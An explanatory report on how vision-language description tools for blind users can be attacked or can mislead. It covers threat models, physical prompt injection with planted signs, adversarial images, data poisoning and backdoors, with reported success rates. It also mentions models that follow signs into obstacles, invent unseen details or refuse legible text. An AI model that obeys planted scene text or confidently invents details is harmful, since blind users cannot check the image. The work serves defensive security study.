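# Security threats to vision-language models used in assistive technology for blind users

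## How visual description tools for blind people work, and who might attack them

Visual description tools are apps and wearable devices that describe images, scenes or print. Blind and low-vision people use them to read post, check labels, find dropped objects and learn what is in a friend's photograph. The tools use artificial intelligence models called vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text that the phone or glasses then read aloud. A VLM that takes a sequence of video frames is called a video language model, or VideoLLM.

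A description can mislead by stating something false or by leaving out something visible that the user needs, which is an omission. The term "misleading output" covers both, whatever the cause. Often the model simply makes a mistake, but a person can also cause one by putting text in front of the camera, altering a picture, or corrupting the model's training data. A misleading output that the user accepts as correct is an undetected error, which is what most attackers would want.

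### From camera to speech

Suppose a blind shopper holds up a jar and asks whether the sauce contains nuts. The first step, capturing the image, is harder without sight because the shopper cannot see whether the label is in the frame. According to *Using Be My AI*, the help page for an AI description feature in the Be My Eyes app, the software compensates by turning on the flash in low light and requesting another picture when the first is out of focus or off centre.

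The phone then sends the picture over the internet. The company behind Be My AI passes each photograph and the accompanying chat to OpenAI, whose GPT model writes the description. Tools that work on live video add a step called frame selection, in which software picks some still frames from the stream. The model never receives anything visible only between those frames.

The model receives more text than the user speaks. *StreetReaderAI* (Froehlich, 2025), a talk on a research prototype that describes Google Street View images to blind people, diagrams the inputs: fixed instructions from the developer, an optional user profile (the example mentions a cane and a service dog), geographic context and the current view. Google Research describes two versions of the prototype's fixed instructions, one that stresses navigation and safety for blind pedestrians and another that adds history and architecture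 for tourists. The prototype can therefore describe the same street differently, depending on instructions the user never hears.

A typical open VLM such as LLaVA has three components. The vision encoder is a neural network that divides the image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers representing its content. The projector, usually a much smaller network, converts those lists into the numerical form that the language model uses for words. The language model receives the converted image and the text as one long sequence and writes an answer piece by piece, choosing each piece based on everything before it. A screen reader or the app's own voice then reads the answer aloud. Be My AI holds the text back until the whole reply is ready, so that the screen reader receives it all at once.

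A visual description system can be written as y = f(q, x), where x is the image, q is all the accompanying text (the user's question and the developer's instructions) and y is the answer. If E is the encoder, P the projector and L the language model, then f(q, x) = L(q, P(E(x))). For video, x is a series of frames x₁, …, xₙ. f is not strictly a function, because most systems choose among likely words partly at random, so the same image and question can produce different answers. OpenAI and Google do not publish the internals of their commercial models, so the division into three components is more certain for open models than for Be My AI or Google's tools.

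Two features of this arrangement affect security. First, the model receives the words on the jar and the words of the question in the same sequence, and only its training determines which of them it follows. Second, the blind user receives the answer y without the image x. Many different images would produce the answer "no nuts listed", including a photograph of the wrong side of the jar, and the user can't tell from the spoken answer which one the model was given.

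### The tools in use in late 2026

Be My Eyes began as a service that connects blind people with sighted volunteers by video. It now has over 750,000 users and more than 8 million volunteers, according to its page *The app that describes the world for you*. The company's help page *Be My AI Image to text assistance* explains how its automated tool, Be My AI, works. Users take a picture and hear a description, then can ask follow-up questions, add pictures from other angles, or call a volunteer if the answer does not satisfy them. Be My AI describes only still pictures, and the company's privacy policy, in force since 1 September 2026, still treats video submissions to the AI as something for the future. The help page also tells users not to rely on Be My AI for medicines, dosages or other safety matters.

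Microsoft's Seeing AI app has separate channels for different tasks. Microsoft's *Seeing AI app launches on Android* lists channels that read short text aloud as soon as it appears in front of the camera, guide the user in capturing a full page, scan barcodes, and describe scenes, with a richer description on request. Individual channels may have changed since the Android launch. The app is still in use. In CBS News' *AI-powered glasses help blind people run races, navigate cities and gain independence*, Michael Cush, a blind trainer in New York, uses it with Be My Eyes and smart glasses to find building numbers and read signs.

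Smart glasses let users get descriptions without holding a phone. Meta's *Our AI Wearables Are “Changing the Game” for Disabled People* (2026) describes a button that the wearer can set to ask the AI for a description of the surroundings. It also presents outside apps that run on the glasses, including OOrion, which locates objects, reads text and detects obstacles with live audio feedback. Be My Eyes offers human help on the same glasses, but Be My AI does not run on wearables. This difference matters for security because most attacks on VLMs would not work on a volunteer on a video call.

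The newest of the main tools is Guided Vision, a mode of Google's voice assistant Gemini Live. Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility*, reported its launch on Android phones on 1 October 2026. The user shares the camera, hears descriptions in real time, asks questions, and gets spoken directions such as "pan right" or "step back". Digital Matters' *Guided Vision in Gemini Live* (2026), which quotes Google's launch post and help pages, adds that the mode needs Android 9 or later and is reaching users gradually. Google says it helps with fine print, nearby objects, colour matching and unfamiliar rooms. Google developed the mode with Aira, a company whose trained staff describe scenes to blind customers over video. Aira supplied tens of thousands of hours of interpretation data, and more than 1,000 of its volunteer testers tried the model. Google's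 Android site also presents Lookout, an older app that identifies objects through the phone's camera.

Digital Trends' *Guided Vision brings Gemini real-time visual assistance for accessibility* reports that Google says Guided Vision is not a mobility aid and that nobody should rely on it for navigation or detecting obstacles. The article names Apple's Live Recognition, on the iPhone and Vision Pro, as the earlier counterpart. Such warnings show which uses a maker will vouch for, but they are a poor guide to how people use these tools. Thomas Panek, the blind head of the charity Lighthouse Guild, ran the New York City Half Marathon in March 2026 with Meta's glasses as his main guide and a safety runner nearby.

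The best figures on use come from the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB), a US non-profit organisation. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, analysed the answers of 622 people who used AI visual description, drawn from a 2025 survey of 1,735 US adults. Of the 622, 290 were blind or had low vision, and their use looked like this:

| Use of AI visual description | Share of the 290 blind or low-vision users |
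|---|---|
| Reading text | 93% |
| Describing photographs | 78% |
| Describing scenes | 78% |
| Finding out details of an object, such as what is in a can | 76% |
| Describing videos | 39% |
| Using it at least once a day | 51% |

Only 9% of the sighted users in the survey used such descriptions daily. The figures predate Guided Vision, so they probably understate live camera use today. In an earlier survey, reported in *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025), 87% of 106 visually impaired respondents said they "use or would use" AI for visual assistance. That figure combines current users with people who are only willing to try it, so it is weak evidence of actual adoption. The survey's list of tasks is more useful, and includes identifying products while shopping or cooking, choosing outfits and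 interpreting facial expressions. In most of these tasks, someone other than the user made what is in front of the camera.

### Who could attack, and with what

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they can access and what they want. The one below is inferred from how these products take in pictures and data. It leaves out attacks that would threaten any app, such as stealing passwords or intercepting connections.

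An attacker's options depend heavily on their access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's internals, including the numerical weights learned in training, and can calculate how a change to the image will change the answer. A black-box attacker can at most submit pictures and read the replies.

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | Access to the model | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
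| Stranger who posts a sign | Text or objects in a public place | Usually black-box | Sending someone the wrong way, a prank, an opening for theft |
| Seller | Packaging, menus, price tags, product photographs | Usually black-box | A sale that an honest description would have lost |
| Sender of images | Every pixel of a picture that the user receives or finds online | Usually black-box | Fraud, harassment, false news |
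| Data contributor | Some of the pictures, recordings or captions in the training data | Usually black-box, with influence before release | A false behaviour that stays in the finished model |
| Supplier | The model, its fixed instructions, or a component of the app | White-box for whoever holds the model | Commercial bias, sabotage, pressure on the app's maker |

A stranger with a sign has the least control, because someone else's camera captures the sign at an angle and in light the stranger did not choose, and the stranger cannot know which tool a passer-by is using. Large plain text survives those conditions better than a finely computed pattern would, so the natural method is physical prompt injection, which means placing text in the camera's view that the model treats as an instruction or as fact. A seller can use the same method in better conditions, because the customer holds the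 package close to the camera and asks about it. According to the AFB's figures, reading print and identifying products are among blind users' most common uses of these tools.

An attacker who supplies an image file does not need the user to photograph anything. Be My AI accepts pictures from the phone's gallery, and a "Describe with Be My Eyes" command sends it public pictures from web pages and social media. The model then receives the file as the attacker made it, apart from any compression along the way. The attacker can therefore use an adversarial perturbation, which is a change to an image computed to make a model misread it. Such changes can depend on small differences in pixel values that a camera would blur away.

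A data contributor can attack a model long before the user takes a picture, by corrupting the training data so that the trained model errs as the attacker wants. This is called data poisoning, and some products are more exposed to it than others. Be My Eyes' *Privacy Policy* (2026) rules out training on Be My AI photographs and queries, both by the company and by its AI provider. However, the company can license recorded video calls between users and volunteers to AI developers, and has already given some to Microsoft for training. Someone who stages calls could therefore, in principle, place material in a training set, though one contributor's share would be tiny and Microsoft may screen what it receives. The data behind Guided Vision came through Aira, which uses professional interpreters, so it should be harder for an anonymous contributor to poison.

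Public collections are another route into a model's training data. Karamolegkou and colleagues tested open models on VizWiz, a research collection of photographs and questions from visually impaired people. The two models trained on VizWiz questions, PaliGemma and MiniCPM-V-2.6, answered its English questions best, at 75.6% and 72.2%. The test covered general models and involved no attacker, but the results suggest that training on sound data of this kind improves a model's answers, and flawed data would presumably make them worse.

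Suppliers have the most direct access to the answers users receive. Be My Eyes depends on OpenAI's model, and Meta's toolkit lets other firms put their own apps on its glasses. The attacker could be the supplier itself, or a dishonest employee or an intruder in its systems with the same access. A supplier could also pass on a model with a backdoor, a learned false behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger.

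The models behind Be My AI and Guided Vision are black boxes to everyone outside the supplying firm, but anyone can query them. Be My AI is free, so an attacker can photograph a draft sign, listen to the description and revise the wording until the description comes out as intended. An attacker can also develop an image on an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the closed model. If a product is built directly on an open model, the attacker doesn't face this uncertainty. Open models appeal to small developers because they have no fee per request and can make it possible to keep pictures on the user's own device. Users want that privacy. In the AFB survey, 60% preferred AI to a human reader for sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images.

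Researchers usually measure an attack's strength by its attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the output meets the attacker's stated goal. This rate is an upper limit on how often the attack would deceive a blind user, because the user may still catch the false answer through non-visual verification, which means checking by touch, sound, smell, context, another device or another person.

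### Who has to be fooled

Most research on adversarial perturbations has assumed that the victim, or at least a supervisor, can see. The attacker looks for an altered image x′ such that f(q, x′) = y* and d(x, x′) ≤ ε, where y* is the answer the attacker wants, d measures how different the original and altered images are, and ε is the largest difference allowed. Researchers keep ε small so that a person looking at x′ would notice nothing odd. This limit makes attacks harder, and a good part of the technical literature is about working within it.

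If a blind person is alone, an attacker can make a large, colourful change to an image, as long as the model gives the answer the attacker wants. The attacker only has to hide the change from other people who might look, so the size limit on the change (ε) depends on the place. On a busy pavement or a supermarket shelf, sighted passers-by and staff will see a strange sign or sticker and may remove it. Sighted people may never see a picture that someone opens at home from a private message. This is an inference from the users' situation, without a measurement of how much easier it makes an attack.

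Users can still discover a crude alteration in several ways. Many people with low vision can make out large shapes, colours or big print, and would notice it themselves. Be My AI has a button for calling a volunteer about a picture, and the volunteer would see at once what the model had misread. The app also archives chats for 30 days, so a sighted friend can check the photograph later. To get past these checks, an attacker has to hide the alteration or count on the user seeing no reason to ask. In the second case, y* has to be a plausible answer for the object in the picture, such as a jar, a bus stop or a letter from the bank.

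The concern here is any difference between the model's description and what a sighted person at the same spot would report. A sighted user of the same app can catch such a difference with a glance. Ordinary deceit, such as a forged letter or a false price tag, is a separate problem because it fools sighted readers too, and a tool that reads the text out accurately has worked correctly.

### Whether it has happened

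The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, records no deliberate attack on a blind user through a visual description tool. Its *Blind people* page, which covers incidents that harmed this group, lists only Incident 830, dated April 2024. That incident involved no attacker or camera; faulty automated accessibility add-ons for websites mislabelled content and interfered with screen readers.

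The lack of recorded attacks is weak evidence of safety. The database depends on people submitting reports, and its one entry for blind people is more than two years older than Guided Vision. Users don't report errors they don't notice, and those who do catch a false description have good reason to assume the model made a mistake. In the AFB survey, 21% of the blind and low-vision users said that a mistake by the AI had hurt them, and a planted error would be hard to pick out among so many accidental ones. Still, deliberate attacks may well be rare simply because most of the possible gains in the table are small or uncertain and there are older, simpler ways to cheat a blind person.

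## Errors that arise without an attacker

VLMs produce false descriptions every day without anyone trying to cause them, and these ordinary errors are the baseline for judging an attack.

An invention is a description of something that isn't in the picture, such as an expiry date on a blank lid. A misidentification describes something visible as something else, such as canned pears as canned peaches. Both put false information into the description, unlike omissions. Researchers usually group inventions and misidentifications as "hallucinations", and some of their measurements exclude omissions.

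### Why a model describes what isn't there

At each step of its answer, a VLM gives every possible next word a probability. Bayes' rule gives an idealised picture of how the image and the text share in that choice:

P(w | x, t) ∝ P(w | t) · P(x | w, t)

Here w is a candidate word, x is the image, and t is the text so far, including the question and the part of the answer already written. The first factor on the right, P(w | t), is the language prior, which is how likely the word is from the text alone. The second is how well the image fits the word. A sharp photograph of a soft-drink label might fit "Sprite" a thousand times better than "Pepsi", in which case the prior hardly matters. If the brand name is outside the frame, both words fit about equally well, and the model tends to write the more common one, just as fluently as when the name is visible.

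Measurements inside VLMs show something similar to this product, although the models don't calculate it explicitly. In each layer of a language model, an attention step gathers information from the image and the earlier words, and a feed-forward step then transforms it using associations learned in training. *FADE* (2026) measured how far each step pushed a general VLM towards the correct answer. Attention pushed towards it both in 40 correct answers (+1.2 on average) and in 10 wrong ones (+0.8). The feed-forward steps in layers 16 to 22 contributed +8.4 in the correct answers and −3.5 in the wrong ones. So in the wrong answers, the model had picked up useful evidence from the image, but learned associations outweighed it. Ten wrong answers are a small sample, however.

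Other errors arise when the model makes too little use of the image. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) examined the object words in 500 captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, a fairly old open model. About 28% of the words generated with the least attention to the image named objects that weren't there, compared with 9–12% of the words generated with more attention. Errors may remain at higher attention partly because the model attended to the wrong part of the image, since *Contrast Where It Matters* (2026) found that a different object in the picture can lead to a false answer. *Residual Decoding* (2026) describes language priors as the most extensively studied cause of hallucination, but they may not be the most common cause in assistive use. These papers studied general models.

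### Blurred, badly framed and rotated photographs

In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy models lose on flawed photographs. They selected 1,859 pictures of packaged products from the VizWiz collection. Of these, 729 had no quality problem and 1,130 had at least one, though at least three of five sighted annotators could still describe each picture.

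Four general models captioned every picture: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the open models Llama 3.2 90B and Molmo 72B. Researchers checked all 7,436 captions by hand. A caption counted as correct only if it gave the right product, brand and variety and contained no serious false detail.

| Problem in the photograph | Pictures | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
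| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |
| Blur, bad framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |
| All pictures with a problem | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |

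In a statistical model fitted to all the captions, blur cut the odds of a correct caption by 88%. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so accuracy falls by less than 88%. For GPT-4.1, the fitted model implies that accuracy falls from about 97% on a clean picture to about 82% on a blurred one.

The captions show the models using their language prior to fill in missing text. One photograph of a twelve-pack of Sprite Zero showed the word "Zero" but not the brand name. GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper Zero, and the other three models called it Pepsi. In another photograph, part of the name "Tide Pods" was cut off, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini filled in the missing letters correctly. Guessing from context is often useful to a blind shopper, so a developer can't simply remove it.

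The models made worse errors on a blurred photo of a can of kidney beans. Gemini called it sliced strawberries in syrup and quoted words that weren't on the label, Llama called it tomato soup, and Molmo called it turkey chili. Small differences between photos also affected the answers. All four models failed to identify a blurred, rotated box of the cough medicine Mucinex when half of the letter M was outside the frame, but three of them identified it correctly in a second photo that showed the whole M.

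These percentages are not error rates for Be My AI or Seeing AI, because the researchers chose the mix of photographs, left out those that most annotators found unrecognisable, and sent the rest straight to the models, without an app that might ask for a better photograph. But both apps used a GPT-4-class model at the time, so GPT-4.1 is a reasonable stand-in for the part that writes the description.

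In March 2025, Garg and colleagues also surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who regularly used AI image descriptions. Respondents rated how often they met various errors on a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently). Captions that were accurate but lacked critical information scored highest (3.82), followed by partly correct captions (3.32), inaccurate captions (3.24), captions with extra false details (3.01), and completely made-up captions (2.66).

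Omission is the most common problem in these ratings, but users can rate only the errors they notice. Someone who asks for the shade of a lipstick and hears everything else on the label will notice the omission, but may never notice a wrong brand name if it is believable. One respondent's tool described canned pears as peaches. The reverse mistake would have been more dangerous, because her husband is very allergic to peaches and she could have served them to him.

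### Misread print

Reading text is the most common use of these tools, and it was also what the app did worst in the best field study of them. For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people a research app for two weeks in late 2024. The app, VisionPal, imitated Seeing AI and ran on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Participants photographed whatever they liked, heard a one-sentence description and could then ask questions. The researchers collected 551 uses and checked the answers against the photographs.

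The app's first descriptions contained no hallucination in 91.8% of cases, although a single sentence offers few chances for error and the score didn't penalise omissions. The app did worse on follow-up questions. Of 549 questions that the photograph could answer, it answered 56.6% correctly and another 6.4% partially but without false information. Another 122 answers (22.2%) contained false information. The app declined to answer 10.8% of the questions, and the rest received irrelevant replies or failed for technical reasons.

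Among the 156 questions about text and graphics, the share of answers with false information rose to 34.6%. The errors included wrong cooking times, addresses and medicine doses, such as 100 mg instead of 200 mg. The app also declined to answer 28 of these questions, mostly because the model treated the content as sensitive. When text was unreadable, the app tended to give a confident answer anyway. This combination serves blind users very badly, because the app can refuse to read a legible letter but guess at a medicine dose it cannot make out.

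Participants nevertheless gave the app an average of 3.76 out of 5 for trust. Only 26 of the 446 uses with a completed survey received one of the two lowest trust scores. That figure counts whole uses and the 22.2% counts single answers, so subtracting one from the other would not give the number of undetected errors, but the gap suggests that many false answers raised no suspicion. In one error that was noticed, the app said a piece of cheese had no visible blue mould, but a friend who was there saw some.

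Models misread print partly because they use meaning to fill in what they can't see. *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025) reports that general models read meaningful words in photographs accurately but fail when those words are replaced with meaningless strings. This suggests that an ordinary word like "soup" should be less likely to be misread than an unfamiliar drug name or a serial number. A dose poses a similar problem because "100 mg" and "200 mg" both make sense, so meaning doesn't indicate which one is printed.

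Specific training can reduce this guessing. In *Seeing is Believing?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a test from identity cards, invoices and prescriptions with artificial blur, low contrast and covered areas. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, to identify which parts of a document it could read reliably. Its hallucination-free accuracy was about 28 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's. Blind users' photographs may differ from these artificially damaged documents, but the result shows that a stronger general model doesn't necessarily guess less.

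### Questions the image cannot settle

A user who can't see the picture will sometimes ask about something that isn't in it. Karamolegkou and colleagues tested this with 882 questions about 98 videos recorded by blind and low-vision people. Some of the questions were about things the footage didn't show. When asked what was written on a parcel, the model answered "Amazon", although the video didn't contain enough information to tell.

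All seven open models that took video did badly on these questions, with scores ranging from 7.7% correct for LLaVA-Video to 17.7% for MiniCPM-V-2.6. Yet LLaVA-Video was the best of the seven at describing things that were in the videos, with 78.2%. Telling the models to admit uncertainty helped only a little, and some then refused questions they could have answered. Another language model graded the answers, so the figures are less certain than hand-checked ones.

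A false assumption in the user's own question can also lead a model to give an answer that doesn't match the image. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested this by asking models to describe, for example, four waterlilies in a picture of three. The models often corrected the number when there were few objects, but accepted it more often as the count rose. In three models, the paper traced the effect to a small set of attention heads, which are separate units within the attention step. Switching these off reduced such errors by at least 40%.

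A vision-language model can answer a question about an image even when it receives no image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares the model's answers with and without an image to find those that only appear to depend on it. If the model gives the same answer without an image as it does with many different images, it is probably answering from the question.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave general models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, visual questions in 20 categories with the images removed. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time, inventing details such as number plates and expiry dates. When the researchers added instructions common in standard tests, most of the models did so 90–100% of the time. A failed upload has the same effect, because the model describes a picture it never received. An app can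 prevent this by checking that the image arrived before it sends the question, but the study didn't test whether any assistive app does this.

### How many users say an error has hurt them

Hanuschock and Silverman report that 61 of the 290 blind and low-vision users in the AFB survey (21%) said an AI mistake had hurt them, compared with 29 of the 332 sighted users (9%). Sighted users can look at the object and correct a false description before acting on it, which probably explains part of the difference. Blind users also use the tools far more often and may use them for more serious matters, so they have more chances to be hurt. The survey can't separate these causes.

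One respondent asked an AI tool for the directions on a tube of skin medicine and heard instructions to chew four tablets twice a day. Another used AI to fill in tax forms that didn't work with a screen reader and received information that would have led to serious mistakes. Both caught the error, the first because it was absurd and the second by checking with another person. A believable error, such as an instruction to apply the cream four times a day instead of twice, might well have gone unnoticed.

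In these self-reports, about one blind user in five remembered an instance of harm. The reports don't give an error rate, because the survey didn't count how many descriptions each person had heard. They also don't identify the model at fault or show whether anyone had tampered with the image. Respondents interpreted "hurt" for themselves and may have included errors caught in time. Undetected errors are missing unless their effects came to light later.

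The survey's accuracy ratings have the same weakness. Of all 622 users, 8% called the descriptions extremely accurate, 57% mostly accurate, 29% somewhat accurate and 1% not at all accurate. Disabled users, most of them blind or low-vision, gave slightly higher ratings than nondisabled users. This may be because they are better at using the tools or because they miss more of the mistakes.

### Whether newer models have fixed this

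The studies with blind people's own photographs and videos used models from 2024 and early 2025, and there seem to be no published results for newer models on this kind of material. Assistive research is slow to take up new models. For example, *Exploring the Use of VLMs for Navigation Assistance* (2026) still tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, along with a Claude model. In one scene, Gemini wrongly identified a chair as occupied and reported that no others were free.

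Models have clearly improved on general tests. In *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), a collection of visual tasks that models find hard, GPT-5 scored 42%, 71% and 65% on three groups of tasks. The later GPT-5.5 scored 56%, 85% and 84%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66%, 82% and 84%. The older studies of blind users therefore probably understate the accuracy of current models. The tendency to answer without evidence may be harder to reduce, since Asadi and colleagues found that newer versions of a model sometimes invented images more often than older ones.

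### Why an attack can pass for an ordinary mistake

If a seller alters a package so that a visual description tool names the wrong variety of food, the customer hears a fluent, specific answer of the right general type. Ordinary errors sound the same, as when a tool misidentified Sprite as Pepsi. The attacker doesn't need to imitate ordinary errors carefully, because they range from naming the wrong flavour to reporting a can of strawberries.

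A user who notices a false answer will also nearly always be right to blame the model rather than an attacker. In the VisionPal study, 22.2% of answers were false. If we use that rate as a rough guide and assume, purely for illustration, that an attacker plants one answer in a thousand, a thousand answers would contain about 222 ordinary errors and one planted one. If the user is equally likely to notice either kind, the chance that a noticed error is an attack is 1 in 223, or about 0.4%. Even if ordinary errors fell to 2% of answers, that chance would be less than 5%.

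Retaking the picture can help with ordinary errors, as the two Mucinex photographs show. A planted sign that works from many angles would produce the same false answer each time, and a user could reasonably take that agreement as confirmation. Some ordinary errors also repeat. The open models that Karamolegkou and colleagues tested recognised only 21–44% of assistive items, such as a liquid level indicator, and one called that device a measuring cup. A second photograph from the same position wouldn't necessarily fix that. The user can therefore learn little about the cause from repeated answers alone, and someone has to inspect the image.

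Omissions would be the hardest errors to trace to an attacker. If a description leaves out an allergy warning, the user hears nothing unusual, and the developer could mistake the omission for an ordinary error. This is an inference from ordinary errors, as none of these studies tested whether blind users notice planted omissions.

### Average accuracy and resistance to attack

Let c(q, x) be 1 if the model answers question q about image x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Average accuracy, A, is the mean of c(q, x) over a set of ordinary images. Let S(x) be all the versions of image x that an attacker could produce, including the unaltered one. Accuracy under attack, R, is the mean, over the same images, of the lowest value of c(q, x′) for any x′ in S(x). Because S(x) includes the unaltered image, R can be anywhere from 0 to A. A model that answers correctly for 99% of ordinary packages, but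 is wrong whenever a certain sticker is in view, will score 99% on a test without stickers.

Tests without an attacker show that a model's average score is a poor guide to its performance under particular conditions. GPT-4.1 scored 98.5% on clean product photographs but 57.3% on those with both blur and rotation. LLaVA-Video was the best model on questions the videos could answer and the worst on questions they couldn't. An attacker could look for the conditions where these models are weakest.

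A high score may not reflect good use of the image. Asadi and colleagues gave four leading models the questions from six standard visual tests without the pictures, and the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. The team also trained a small text-only model on a set of questions about chest X-rays, and it beat the leading VLMs and, on average, the radiologists. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) argues that better scores in document reading may also partly reflect skill at predicting language, which fails when the print is unclear.

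Better accuracy probably helps against some attacks. A model that relies more on clear visual evidence should be harder to mislead with a vague suggestion, and fewer ordinary errors would make planted ones easier for a developer to spot. But better accuracy could make other attacks more effective. A model that gets better at reading small or slanted print will describe more packages correctly, but it will also read more of the text that a stranger puts in front of the camera.

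## Misleading text placed in the camera's view

A blind user who asks for the way out of a building needs a tool that reads the exit sign and uses it in the answer. The same ability makes physical prompt injection possible. Someone can post text instructing the model, for example, to leave the stairs out of its answer, and the model may follow the instruction. The text can also make a false claim, such as that the floor ahead is level, which the model may treat as true. A sighted person can disregard either text because the stairs are in plain view.

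### Why models trust text over images

A VLM's language model receives the words on a sign and the user's question in one sequence. The sequence may mark where the image begins and ends, but those markers alone don't make the model follow the user's words over the sign's. Only training can teach it which to follow, and training seems to teach models to trust text in general.

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, gave ten general VLMs questions about images, each with a short text that pointed to a wrong answer. To measure which source a model followed, they used only the questions on which the image alone and the text alone had led it to different answers:

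text preference = p_text / (p_text + p_image)

Here p_text is the share of those questions on which the model, given both sources, repeated its text-only answer, and p_image is the share on which it repeated its image-only answer. On everyday photographs, text preference was 85.5% for the open model LLaVA-NeXT-7B, 27.1% for GPT-4o and 9.6% for Claude Sonnet. The wrong text cut LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy from 79.5% to 28.7%, and GPT-4o's from 78.4% to 70.8%. The models made these mistakes even though the researchers had warned them the text might contain errors.

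Text had more influence when it was relevant to the question. Models also tended to follow the text when they had high confidence in the answer based on the text and low confidence in the answer based on the image. A dim, badly framed photograph of a staircase with a large, clear notice beside it would create that combination, although this is an inference and the study didn't use blind people's photographs. Telling a model to focus on the image helped very little. The open model Qwen2-VL-7B had a text preference of 16.8% when told to focus on the text and 14.2% when told to focus on the image.

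Deng and colleagues suggest that the preference comes from an imbalance in the training data. Suppose a model learns from N text-only examples and M examples that combine text and images, and let ε be the error that arises because the two kinds of data pull the model in different directions. Under simplifying assumptions, their upper bound on the model's error includes the term N/(N+M) · ε for tasks with images and M/(N+M) · ε for text-only tasks. With 99 text-only examples for every example with an image, these terms are 0.99ε and 0.01ε. The imbalance is therefore a plausible cause, but an upper bound can't prove that it is the actual one.

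In these experiments, the misleading text reached the model as typed words next to the image. A sign is harder for an attacker to use because the model must first read it from the picture, but this offers limited protection. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports that the accuracy of 99 VLMs dropped by 26% on average on the SCAM benchmark, which uses real photographs containing misleading words.

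### From edited photographs to printed signs

Early attacks pasted a wrong word onto the middle or margin of a picture. *SceneTAP* (Cao, Xing and colleagues, 2024) made the words fit the scene. It used GPT-4o to choose a plausible wrong answer and a suitable surface, such as a wall or a shirt, and then used an image generator to paint the words there. The text worked best when it suited both the question and the scene and was close to the object being asked about.

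Cao and colleagues' attack, which places misleading text in a scene, raised GPT-4o's rate of wrong answers from 35.6% to 52.4% on everyday questions and from 47.1% to 73.4% on questions about driving scenes. The added text therefore accounts for only about 17 and 26 percentage points of those error rates. The attacker also had to know the picture and the question in advance. Cao and colleagues printed texts for four real scenes and photographed the scenes again. This showed that the attack could work on photographs of printed text, but it did not provide a success rate.

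Someone who puts up a sign doesn't know what picture a passer-by will take. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) therefore searched for signs that would work across many views of a scene, adjusting both the wording and the colours. In a simulated drone landing, signs designed for one view misled GPT-4o in 84.4% of tests on that view but only 48.4% on new images. Signs designed for many views succeeded in 72.8% of tests on the images used in the search and 71.4% on new ones. Wording mattered more than appearance, as good wording in plain colours succeeded 25.5% of the time, compared with 6.3% for poorly chosen wording in optimised colours.

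Burbano and colleagues also tested printed signs with a small robot car that had an obstacle in its path. With a sign on the obstacle, GPT-4o chose to drive on in 87.8% of cases, compared with 4.3% without one. The open model InternVL2.5 8B did so in 54.3% of cases, compared with 17.4%. In one explanation, GPT-4o mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a collision but treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to go forward. In the team's simulation of a drone choosing between two roofs, the drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but chose the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs when a sign labeled it safe.

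The CHAI attacker knows the system's task and its fixed instructions. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) did not assume this knowledge and chose texts that should work even if the attacker doesn't know the user's question. They photographed printed texts from a small camera vehicle, and the texts misled six general models in 80–98% of navigation tests. The attack's success rate against GPT-4o fell from 93% at one metre to 36% at five metres, and from 93% straight on to 12% at an angle of 60 degrees. These rates may be high partly because the researchers gave every model the same name, and models more readily followed texts that used it. Assistive products also have well-known names, so a security test should include texts that use them.

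### A test with photographs from smart glasses

The study closest to assistive use is *Devil in the Lens* by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), who took photographs with Meta's smart glasses and gave them to 12 general models. The photographs therefore have the viewpoint and quality of a wearable camera, but the results don't show how Meta's assistant or any other finished product would respond.

The attacker in this study can place text in the scene but can't access the model, the glasses or the user's question. Li and colleagues defined six scenarios with different goals:

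- The model refuses to analyse what is in view, such as slides in a meeting.
- The model gives the wrong direction to an exit.
- The model gives false assurance that there is no danger where there are stairs.
- The model uses an offensive word.
- The model describes a person negatively.
- The model describes an event negatively.

The paper presents the exit scenario as a threat to visually impaired users. Its opening illustration shows a visually impaired user asking whether it is safe to walk ahead.

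Because the attacker doesn't know the question, the text has to work for many likely ones. The paper expresses the goal as:

π* = arg max E[A(f(q, g(x; π)))]

Here π is a planted text with its size, position and angle, and g(x; π) is the image x with that text in the scene. As before, f is the model and q is the question. A is 1 if the answer meets the attacker's goal and 0 if it doesn't, and E is the average over questions people are likely to ask in that type of place. Suppose one text always works when a user asks about stairs, but never when the user asks "Is it safe to walk ahead?" or "What is in front of me?". Its average over the three questions is 33%. A text that works half the time for each question averages 50%, so the attacker would choose that one.

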